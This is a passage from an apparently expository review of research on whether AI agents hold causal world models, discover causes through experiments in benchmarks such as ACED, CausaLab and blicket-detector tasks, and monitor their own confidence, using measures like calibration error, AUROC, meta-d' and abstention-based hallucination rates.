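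Cifuentes also proves that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. Suppose the agent has to choose between "the next r restarts all work" and "the next restart fails". If restarts work with probability 0.8, a perfect agent chooses the run of successes when r = 7, because that has a probability of 0.21 and a failure has a probability of 0.20. When r = 8, the run is less likely than the failure, so the agent chooses the failure. These two choices show that the probability of a restart working is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

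The extension to partly hidden environments is weaker than it sounds, as Cifuentes acknowledges. The goals in the proof refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The proof also sets no time limit. The agent's first action commits it to one half of the goal. After that, it can do as well as possible by acting at random until the right states have come up often enough, so only the first choice shows what it knows. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The result does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. For instance, if all the states look the same, an agent can be perfect at such goals and know nothing about the states.

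Nayebi approaches hidden states through the agent's memory and assumes only that the agent's regret is low on average. The proof again relies on bets. If an outage has a probability of 0.8, an agent that bets against it wins 20% of the time instead of 80%, losing three quarters of the wins it could have had. An agent that loses only 3% of its possible wins on such bets can therefore bet the wrong way at most 4% of the time. If the outage has a probability of 0.51, betting the wrong way loses only about 4% of possible wins, so the agent could do it every time without much harm to its average. Low average regret therefore shows that an agent can recognize events that are clearly likely or unlikely, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent judges events with probabilities near 0.5.

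Suppose the latest log looks the same on two nights, but on one of them an engineer began moving the database an hour ago. An outage has a probability of 0.8 on that night and 0.2 on the other. If the agent's memory is the same on both nights, it will bet the same way on both, and its average regret will be 37.5%. An agent with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes the two nights. Nayebi describes this as belief-like memory, because it has to preserve the past differences that matter for predicting the future.

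The same argument applies to longer-lasting conditions. A rise in load might be harmless during a holiday sale but the first sign of an attack in a normal week. If the latest observation doesn't show which situation the agent is in, the agent has to track it in memory. Nayebi calls such conditions regimes and compares the variables that track them to emotions, which also influence many decisions at once, but does not claim that agents feel anything.

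Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which change has occurred. They argue that this makes their conclusion stronger, because coping with an unknown change is harder and requires at least as much knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work out which environment they are in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and good policies usually pass through that state, a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between the two.

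But the difference could be as simple as a note reading "holiday sale", which would satisfy this theorem without containing any information about how the servers behave during a sale. To recover how the environment works from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would do on a whole family of test goals.

None of this gives a similar reason to expect metacognition. An agent that remembers which regime the servers are in has a belief about the servers, not about its own reasoning. An agent could win every bet in these proofs without any idea of how reliable its reasoning is, because no bet depends on that.

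### Interventions but not counterfactuals

Nayebi also asks which of Pearl's levels the recovered model reaches. If nothing else influences both the choice of action and its result, choosing an action is equivalent to intervening, and the transition probabilities are the effects of interventions. The policy of an agent with low average regret on multi-step goals must then encode approximately correct predictions of what each action would do.

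Experiments can leave counterfactual questions open. In the earlier example of an outage under heavy load, two accounts of the servers implied the same result for every experiment but different answers about whether a lighter load would have prevented that outage.

Nayebi proves that an agent can know the exact effect of every action, and achieve every goal as well as possible, without having the information to answer what would have happened if it had acted differently. The exception is an environment without chance, where an action in a given state always has the same result, so knowing what it would do is the same as knowing what it would have done. In other environments, the agent needs further assumptions about how chance affects the results of different actions together, and better performance on the goals in these theorems does not supply them. An agent could therefore be excellent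 at running servers and still be unreliable at explaining whether a particular restart saved them.

### Having a model and using it

The theorems show that an outsider can recover a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent stores the model in a recognizable form or reasons with it. Suppose an engineer writes the best bets from the backup example into a table, with one row for each value of q. A program that looks up its bets in this table switches bets at q = 0.375, so an outsider can recover the 0.8. But the program contains no step that uses this number or represents the backup as a cause.

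Richens and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that their theorem proves that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they can't make deeper claims about what the agent knows. Richens and Everitt likewise describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone with the policy could answer every question that the model answers. But the agent itself might place all its bets correctly and still give the wrong answer when a user asks whether backups slow down the server.

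But tables soon become impractical as variables are added. An outsider can leave a yes-or-no variable alone, reverse it or fix it at either value, so ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, even without mixing them. A system of reasonable size that gets all of them right probably computes its decisions from something like a causal model. This argument about efficiency is plausible, but the theorems don't depend on it or prove it.

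Some direct evidence also comes from inside a neural network. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study by Li and colleagues of a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training, which is good evidence that the model uses the representation. But the theorems are about models of what actions do, and a representation of the present board is not yet such a model.

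Another objection is that the theorems assume such an extraordinarily capable agent that they may already assume their conclusion. The agent has to adapt to every mixture of local interventions on every variable that matters, including variables it can't see. Richens and Everitt reply that they assume nothing about how the agent adapts. Deep learning systems can exploit many kinds of regularity, and before the proof it was an open question whether some of these would let an agent adapt without causal knowledge.

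The later results require weaker assumptions. The proof about multi-step goals uses only a small set of either-or goals, and Nayebi assumes good performance on average rather than on every goal. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have a less complete causal model. This is reasonable, and it means the theorems guarantee knowledge only of what the tasks test. An agent managing servers that copes with every possible change in load may know nothing about clocks, so it could still blame the database for something that happened in a different time zone.

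The theorems also don't explain how an agent could learn a causal model. Richens and Everitt say that an incentive to learn one is not enough, because the training data may not contain the necessary information. For example, records of backups and slow mornings alone can't establish which causes which. By the theorem, then, no training method can turn such records into an agent that reliably copes with changes to both variables without further assumptions or data. The transformer that predicted the orbits of planets without learning Newton's law doesn't contradict this, since it only had to predict new examples of the same kind and never faced an intervention.

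Whether any current agent meets the conditions is an empirical question. Richens and colleagues argue that it is better to assume competence than to assume a world model, because competence can be measured. This is true in their 20-state environment, but nobody knows what the best possible policy would achieve on a company's servers, so nobody can calculate an agent's regret there exactly. Failures are easier to observe. If an agent goes wrong when a researcher intervenes on a variable, it does not meet the conditions for that variable, though Richens and colleagues point out that it may still have a good model and plan badly with it.

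### Where the model is in a system of parts

The proofs treat the agent as a single policy that turns information into actions, so they apply both to a language model alone and to an agentic system with a scaffold, a memory file and several tools. If the agentic system as a whole meets the conditions, the causal information must be somewhere in it, but it could be in any of the parts or depend on how they work together.

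Suppose a server agent copes well with all kinds of changes. Its language model may have learned how servers work from its training data. Or an engineer may have written a diagram of the dependencies between programs, which the scaffold adds to every prompt. If an engineer has to approve each restart, the policy includes the engineer's decisions, and the engineer may be the one with the crucial knowledge. None of these cases would be emergence in the system sense.

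A researcher could check this with the betting method by offering the same bets, with the same information, to the whole system and to the language model alone. If the language model alone switches at q = 0.375, it already represents the effect of the backup. If only the whole system does, and no other part contains the answer, the researcher would have evidence of emergence. The method works without access to the weights, but the agent must understand the bets and try to win them.

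The argument can in principle extend to systems with several agents. In their workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan explain how to convert a problem with several decisions into one with a single decision. They also show that one agent that copes with every change can be enough to recover the full causal model, which an outsider can use to derive the best policies for the other agents in the same environment.

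Tools make it harder to say what an agent has learned. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent system could keep checking its surroundings instead of representing them internally. A server agent can do some of this. If it doesn't know how often restarts work, it can try 20 on a spare server and count how many work. Richens and Everitt's main result is about agents that adapt to a changed environment without first practicing in it. If an agent can collect new data first, the theorem implies only that its training and the new data together contain enough information to identify the causal model. An agent could therefore meet the conditions by being good at discovering causes, even if it knew few beforehand.

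## Can agents discover causes they have not read about?

Language models are trained on a lot of text about causes and effects, so they can often name the right cause without working it out. In 2023, Zečević and colleagues called such models "causal parrots". In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) summarize the objection that a model may answer causal questions by repeating memorized correlations instead of reasoning with a causal model.

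Recall is often enough. If the server agent knows from manuals that a full disk stops a database from writing, it doesn't need to rediscover this. But no manual describes a fault that comes from how one company has connected its programs. To find the cause of such a fault, the agent has to collect evidence and reason from it. An agent that can't do this won't cope with the unfamiliar changes that the theorems about causal models assume.

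### Written tests and their shortcuts

In 2023, Jin and colleagues tried to rule out recall with Corr2Cause, a set of questions about variables that have no meaning. Each question gives the correlations among the variables and asks whether a causal claim follows. For example, suppose A, B and C are the only variables, and C is correlated with both A and B, but A and B are not correlated with each other. Then A and B must both cause C, because if C caused either of them, A and B would be correlated too.

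The models discussed earlier succeeded only on questions that resembled their training data. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that even models trained on many similar questions failed when researchers relabelled the variables. Relabelling doesn't change the reasoning required, so the models had probably learned what correct answers tend to look like.

CLadder, another benchmark by Jin and colleagues, uses a program to generate new questions from causal models, which should prevent memorization. Recent models often score above 90% on it. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) investigated how they reach these scores.

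Many CLadder questions describe which variables affect which, give the probability of an outcome with and without some treatment, and ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Just comparing these two probabilities almost always gives the right answer. An agent that used the same shortcut in the earlier example would wrongly conclude that the alert caused the outages.

Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions. It answered 87% of new questions correctly, although nothing in the method resembles causal reasoning. They also deleted the background and the description of the causal structure from each question. A formal solution needs both, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, which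 made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

The deletions don't prove that the models never reason about causes, since a person might also guess the missing causal structure from the variables' names. But a high score on CLadder is poor evidence of causal reasoning, because there are easier ways to get one.

Clarke and colleagues think the models learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data, but outsiders can't check this. A result from CounterBench, a similar benchmark, fits this explanation badly. The leading models scored about 50% on it, no better than guessing, while a random forest scored 79%. If the models had learned the same patterns as the random forest, they should have scored higher.

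Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, controlled for recall more directly. They took pairs of events from short passages and asked three leading models, without showing them the passages, whether one event caused the other. They kept only the pairs for which all three models answered no. The benchmark has 4,145 passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 correctly answered 93% of the questions about identifying a cause, 82% of those about predicting the effect of an intervention and 72% of the counterfactual questions. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were almost the same.

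In this test a model can't rely on having read about the pair elsewhere, but the passage contains the causal link, so the model doesn't have to discover it. One passage describes a patient whose blocked artery went untreated for four hours and damaged the heart, and the counterfactual question is whether finding the blockage earlier would have reduced the damage. Models score lower on such questions, which suggests that they make more mistakes when they have to reason beyond the text. Some of the difference may come from the answer key, though. A language model wrote the expected answers and people checked them, but a short passage rarely contains enough information to settle a counterfactual.

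Hiding variable names doesn't solve the problem either. When Yu and Zhou replaced them with placeholders in CLadder, accuracy on questions about interventions fell by about 7 points. But the replacement garbled at least one question ("Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?"), and most of the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

A more basic limitation is that whoever writes a question has already done most of the discovering by naming the variables that matter and supplying the evidence. A server agent has to decide for itself what to look at and what to change.

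### Experiments in a hidden world

Researchers can test discovery by simulating a world, assigning the causes at random and letting an agent experiment. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses 540 such worlds. Each is a production system whose output has dropped, such as a greenhouse, a hospital ward or a data centre. The agent receives a report that lists about 25 controls it can adjust and 26 signals it can measure. Some of the controls, called levers, act on the cause of the problem. The others relieve the symptoms, do harm or have no effect.

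The names and units are realistic, but each control's role is random, so knowing about real greenhouses helps little. In one world, the irrigation system runs 12.1 times a day, although 25.6 times would be best. This causes a hidden nutrient problem, which damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Soil moisture correlates with the yield only because both depend on a hidden difference between groups of plants. Three treatments reduce the leaf damage without removing its cause.

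The agent can run 15 experiments. In each, it can measure 400 units as they are currently running, or set any combination of controls on a new batch of 400. It sees only its latest result and its notes from the previous turn, but it can write programs to analyse all the data collected so far. At the end it recommends a fix and explains the fault.

Chen and colleagues simulate the fix and pass it if it produces at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix they could find. In the greenhouse, the right irrigation setting raises the weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre, so a fix has to raise it to at least about 1,005 to pass.

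To explain the fault, the agent has to name a signal that reveals the hidden cause, list the misleading signals, and say whether increasing each lever helps or harms. Each of these three parts earns up to one point, and the agent passes if the average is at least 0.8. In a world with three misleading signals, an agent that misses one but gets everything else right scores (1 + 1 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.89 and passes. If it misses two, it scores 0.78 and fails.

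Chen and colleagues accept an agent's answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass. On a sample of 54 worlds, the acceptance rate was 43% for GPT-6 Astra, 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with public weights stayed below 4%.

The worlds have nine different causal structures, and an agent that relies on untested correlations fails in each of them. The table shows how often the fix alone passed.

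| What makes the world difficult | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded signal looks like the cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The ordinary records leave out some units | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| One control improves the reported output but not the real one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
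| Only a middle dose works | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Opus attempted all 540 worlds, while the two GPT models attempted the sample of 54 three times. For the GPT models, 6% is one success in 18 attempts.

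In the subgroup worlds, the agent needs a treatment rule that depends on a measured signal, and it must also fix a second cause. Opus found exactly the right rule in three of these worlds but left out the other fix each time. The agents may stop looking once they have found one cause that explains some of the loss. An agent that fixes only one of two equally important causes recovers about half of the lost output, which is scored as a failure.

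### Where the investigations stop

The simulator can grade every experiment as if it were the final answer, so Chen and colleagues could see how far each agent got. The next table shows the share of the 54 worlds in which an agent reached each stage on its first run.

| Stage | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a lever on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 57% |
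| Tested it in the direction that helps | 89% | 87% | 44% | 54% |
| Ran a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% | 6% |
| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 50% | 39% | 2% |
| Also explained the fault | 41% | 43% | 17% | 2% |

The GPT models nearly always found the right control but often missed the right dose or a second control. Opus often failed to test a control at all, and when it found a working fix, it usually couldn't explain why the fix worked. Across all 12 models, agents that had run a working fix later recommended it 95% of the time, so they rarely failed to recognize success.

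Sol recommended a working fix in at least three worlds where it had never tried one. This could be luck, but an agent with a causal model can calculate the effect of an action it hasn't tried.

A simple script fixed 51% of the worlds, almost as many as the best agent, Astra, which averaged 53%. The script measures the system once, ranks the settings by how strongly they correlate with the output, tests the top three in both directions and then searches for the best dose. Choosing controls and doses at random fixed 13%. About half of the worlds can therefore be fixed with nothing more sophisticated than correlation followed by experiment. An agent's explanation of a fault is better evidence of causal reasoning than its fix, and the script explained faults badly.

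The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because the script kept all its data in memory. When Chen and colleagues showed the agents their full history, Astra fixed 65% of the worlds and its acceptance rate rose from 41% on its first run to 56%. The acceptance rate of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, rose from 4% to 19%, while Sol's didn't change. For at least some models, then, part of what looks like poor causal reasoning is poor note-taking. Differences of this size are uncertain, though, because Sol's acceptance rate fell from 43% to 22% when it simply attempted the same worlds again.

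More experiments also helped Opus. Its acceptance rate rose from 17% to 30% when it could run 30 experiments instead of 15. With 8 experiments, its fix rate fell from 39% to 26%, although this drop could be due to chance.

Agents do much better when they are given the question. In a companion set of tasks, they could collect data before answering questions such as whether one named variable affects another. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% right with one or more agent designs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96% and 100%, although it almost never repaired a production system. The GPT-6 models were best at repairs but scored as low as 62% on these questions with one of the designs.

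The companion tasks also included harder problems, such as choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group. Opus scored 49% on these when it had to guess without data and 94% when it could experiment. The two sets of tasks differed slightly, but the gap is large enough to show that the agent used its evidence. This improvement isn't emergence in the system sense, because the model had nothing to reason from when it was guessing.

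Opus scored 94% as an agent that could write programs and had separate stages for planning, analysis, interpretation and experimental design. It scored 83% without the stages or the ability to write programs. Adding both lowered Astra's score from 64% to 41%, so splitting an agent into specialized stages doesn't reliably improve its causal reasoning.

Chen and colleagues write that an agent might fail because of its causal reasoning, statistics or search, and that separating these would take further controlled experiments. A failure therefore doesn't show that an agent understands causes but doesn't know what to investigate. Even an agent that reasoned perfectly would find it hard to search 25 controls and their doses in 15 experiments. Real engineers can use their knowledge of a system to narrow the search, but ACED is designed to make such knowledge unreliable.

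### Correct predictions from a wrong causal model

ACED checks only a few parts of an agent's explanation. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's whole causal model with the real one. The agent works in a simulated laboratory with two crystals. It starts with records of properties such as temperature, radiation and resonance frequency. It can then adjust some properties of the first crystal and observe how the others respond. Finally, it must predict the frequency of the second crystal, which obeys the same randomly generated laws as the first.

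At each step the agent writes down which properties it thinks affect which, in a format that a program can check. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's proposed causal links that are real with the share of the real links that it found. An agent that proposes nine links, including four of the eight real ones, scores 0.47.

In worlds with six variables, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an average F1 score of 0.47 when it had only records, but it predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time. When it could also experiment, its F1 score rose to 0.80, while the accuracy of its frequency predictions fell to 80%.

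A simple explanation for the high accuracy is that the agent can see all the other properties of the second crystal, so it only needs a formula for the frequency and can ignore how the other properties affect each other. The transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law could take a similar shortcut.

Experiments chosen by somebody else were less useful for finding the causal structure. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prepared series of interventions in four-variable worlds, its accuracy rose to 90% but its F1 score fell.

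Agents also tended to stop too soon. They used only about half of their available experiments, and failed runs ended with hypotheses that contradicted the agent's own data. This weakness is partly metacognitive, since the agent already had evidence that it was wrong and didn't use it. Adding one step in which the agent checked its hypothesis against the data raised its accuracy from 48% to 60% in worlds with four variables.

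### The blicket detector

Researchers can compare models with people on a much simpler discovery task from psychology. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector in 2000 to study how young children learn about causes. The player gets a machine and a set of objects, some of which are "blickets", and has to find out which objects are blickets and which of two rules applies. Either any blicket placed on the machine switches it on, or the machine switches on only when all the blickets are on it.

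Earlier studies found that adults tend to assume any one object is enough to produce an effect, even when the evidence suggests that objects must act together. Preschool children often infer the joint rule more readily. GX-Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models have a bias similar to that of adults.

Suppose there are four objects, A, B, C and D, and A and B are the blickets. A player who expects one object to be enough will try them one at a time. Under the "any" rule, A and B each switch the machine on while C and D do not, so four tests solve the puzzle. Under the "all" rule, the machine stays off every time. The player can then infer the rule, but any set of two or more objects could be the blickets, which leaves 11 possibilities.

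The "all" rule isn't harder in itself. A player can put three objects on the machine at a time, leaving out a different one in each test. The machine stays off when A or B is missing and switches on when C or D is missing, so four tests are enough again. But this method works badly under the "any" rule. A good player has to notice when one method isn't working and switch to the other, which is metacognitive control. A player who does this needs at most eight tests.

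In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults and six language models a puzzle of this kind with four objects. The table shows how many players identified both the objects and the rule when they could choose their own tests.

| Player | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
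| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules, and GPT-5-mini did about as well. The other four models had much more trouble than people with the "all" rule. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models may solve the puzzle easily.

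Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models did worse on the "all" rule than the top human players, whom they defined as people with perfect scores. No model could have beaten that group. GPT-5 wasn't noticeably less efficient than ordinary adults. When it solved the puzzle under the "all" rule, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for adults who solved it. A systematic player would need eight.

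The adults learned best from experiments they had chosen themselves. Under the "all" rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched another person's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% succeeded. GPT-5-mini's trouble with prepared interventions in CausaLab looks similar, although the two experiments are too different to compare closely.

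### Tests that can only confirm

Agents can also choose poor experiments because they look for results that agree with their guesses. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this habit in people in 1960. He told them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three numbers. Someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers that increase by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. Trying 1, 2, 3 would be more informative. The rule was only that the numbers increase, so 1, 2, 3 also fits, which disproves the guess.

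In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models play similar games. They divided the number of tests that contradicted the player's current guess by the number that agreed with it. In Wason's study, this ratio averaged 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the others. For the models, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.72.

The models' success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest. In Wason's study, 21 of 29 people (72%) eventually found the rule. The comparison is rough because the people had only one rule to find, while the models faced many.

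Prompts that psychologists developed for people also helped some models. In one, the player must pick a property of its last test and try the opposite. In another, it must look for two complementary rules instead of one. These prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% for the six models that reason at length before answering. The other models benefited little or not at all.

The "opposites" prompt also helped on a harder version of the blicket task with up to eight objects. It raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, from 57% to 86%, though two other reasoning models improved by only 2 points. Qwen3-32B's gain suggests that it could already use the results of good experiments but didn't choose them without being told to.

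Confirmation bias explains only part of the models' failures. A test case that fits a guessed rule can still disprove it if the real rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues also found that switching on a model's reasoning mode greatly raised its success rate without making it try to disprove its guesses more often.

Chen and colleagues tested only models and scripts, so we don't know whether people would do better than agents on a task as complicated as ACED. The four-object blicket puzzle has just 32 possible answers, and GPT-5 could solve it more often than most adults. An ACED world has about 25 controls with many possible doses, and sometimes a second cause that stays hidden after the agent finds the first. Current agents almost always fail when there are two causes, but nobody has shown that an experienced engineer would succeed in 15 experiments.

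## Do agents know when they are likely to be wrong?

An agent that often misses the cause of a fault would still be useful if it could identify which of its diagnoses were likely to be wrong, because an engineer could then check only those. This requires the agent's confidence to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. The agent also has to act on that difference, for example by flagging its low-confidence diagnoses.

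### How to measure confidence

Suppose a server agent makes 100 diagnoses and reports its confidence in each. Calibration is the agreement between the confidence it reports and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers usually sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

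If the agent reports 95% confidence for half of its diagnoses and gets 80% of those right, and reports 65% for the other half and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong answer, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

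These two measures can disagree completely. The table compares three agents that each get 70 of 100 diagnoses right.

| Confidence the agent reports | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% for 50 diagnoses (40 right), 65% for the other 50 (30 right) | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% for every right diagnosis, 80% for every wrong one | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The agent that always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated but has no metacognitive sensitivity. The engineer knows that about 30 diagnoses are wrong, but not which ones to check. The agent in the bottom row is terribly calibrated, but anyone who compares its old reports with the results will notice that "80%" always means a wrong diagnosis. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads a user to misinterpret a confidence score, while a score with zero sensitivity contains no information.

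An outsider with enough records can therefore repair calibration by relabelling the scores, for example by reading "80%" as 0%. Relabelling can't create sensitivity.

AUROC also has a weakness. Like a simple correlation between confidence and correctness, it depends on how good the agent is at the task itself. Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a judgment about a noisy signal. The agent's ability at the task, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the signal's two possible averages, measured in standard deviations. In the earlier example of the database and network faults, d′ is 2.

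Now suppose the agent monitors itself as well as it can using only the evidence behind its decision. Its AUROC still varies with the difficulty of the task:

| d′ | Decisions that are right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

The agent monitors itself equally well in every row. On an easy task, most errors come from signals close to zero, where the agent is unsure, so its errors are easy to tell apart from its successes. This raises the AUROC, so comparing AUROCs alone would wrongly suggest that the agent monitors itself better on easy tasks.

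Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ at which an agent with ideal self-monitoring would separate its right and wrong answers as well as the real agent does. For example, if an agent has a d′ of 2 but an AUROC of 0.66, its meta-d′ is 1. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 0.5 here. An M-ratio of 1 means the agent's confidence uses all the evidence behind its decision. The ratio can exceed 1 if the agent gets more evidence after deciding, for instance by fetching a new log.

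The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison by Cacioli in which ranking the same models by AUROC and by M-ratio produced exactly opposite orders. Studies of agents mostly report ECE and AUROC because meta-d′ is easiest to apply to questions with a few fixed answers, and a server agent's work rarely takes that form.

### What models know about their answers

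Research on language models' confidence began to grow quickly in 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues found that models could assign well-calibrated probabilities to the answers to multiple-choice questions. They also introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", and showed that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly.

Later results are less encouraging. Van Duijn and colleagues note that models are usually overconfident when they have to state their confidence in words or numbers. The stated number also doesn't measure the same thing as the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. Liu and colleagues report M-ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence and about 0.85 to 1.05 for confidence calculated from word probabilities. The two ranges come from different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models lose information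 when they turn their uncertainty into a number.

The rating scale may cause some of this loss, and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) used meta-d′ to study its effect. Liu and colleagues summarize results in which more than 75% of confidence ratings on the usual 0–100 scale fell on just three values, and a 0–20 scale consistently improved the models' metacognitive efficiency.

A debate with one winner makes overconfidence easy to see, because the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. Prasad and Nguyen found that models on opposite sides could both be highly confident of winning, and that they grew more confident as the debate went on. Cash and colleagues found that models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how well they had done. But some models separated their right predictions from their wrong ones better than people did, for example when predicting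 American football results. Liu and colleagues caution that these comparisons often used fewer than 50 examples.

Sha and colleagues found that reasoning at length before answering made models more accurate on digit-manipulation tasks but worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, even though it gives them more chances to notice a mistake. In some model families, the smallest model had the highest metacognitive sensitivity. Sha and colleagues think a long chain of steps is harder to evaluate. Higher accuracy normally raises AUROC, so a fall in sensitivity despite better accuracy would be a real loss. Digit puzzles are a narrow test, though, and the same may not happen when an agent diagnoses a server.

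Confidence might also be the wrong thing to ask about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 kinds of task, from coding to recognizing emotions. After each answer, the model rated its effort, its understanding of the task, its ability to do it and its confidence from 1 to 10. It also rated three emotional qualities, such as how pleasant the task was.

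Reported effort and ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did. For models from commercial developers, using the best single rating instead of confidence raised AUROC by an average of 10.1 points (out of 100) on standard tasks and 6.7 points on hard ones. Some of this gain must come from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. But effort was most often the best predictor, and it was less overoptimistic than confidence. The emotional ratings were almost useless for predicting errors.

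A rating of "high effort" could mean that the model noticed itself struggling, or just that the question looks hard, which anybody could see by reading it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on this and treat the ratings only as useful signals. The source of the signal hardly matters to an engineer deciding what to check, but it matters a lot for metacognition, because only a model that noticed itself struggling would be monitoring its own thinking.

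### Whether to answer or abstain

The simplest form of metacognitive control is to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, measures this with factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes those it answered partially or not at all.

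Leading models differ greatly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting at which it reasons longest. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

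A model can get a low rate without any self-knowledge, so these rates don't show that Argon knows what it doesn't know and that Astra lacks this ability. For example, two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first attempts 58 questions that it knows and 2 that it doesn't, so it answers 2 of the 42 questions it didn't get right, a rate of about 5%. The second skips 95 questions at random and answers the other 5, getting 3 right and 2 wrong. Its rate is lower, at 2 out of 97, or about 2%.

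Something similar may explain why some tiny models rank near the top. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Its name indicates about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It seems unlikely that this model understands the limits of its knowledge better than Claude or GPT-6.2 does, and a general habit of declining to answer is a simpler explanation for its low rate.

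A high hallucination rate can also mislead. Suppose a model is 60% sure of every answer, and exactly 60% of its answers are right. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, the model should answer every question, which would score 20 out of 100. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, even though its confidence was perfectly calibrated and it made the best possible decisions.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score of this kind, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the accuracy or the hallucination rate, it shows roughly what each model did with 100 questions:

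| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

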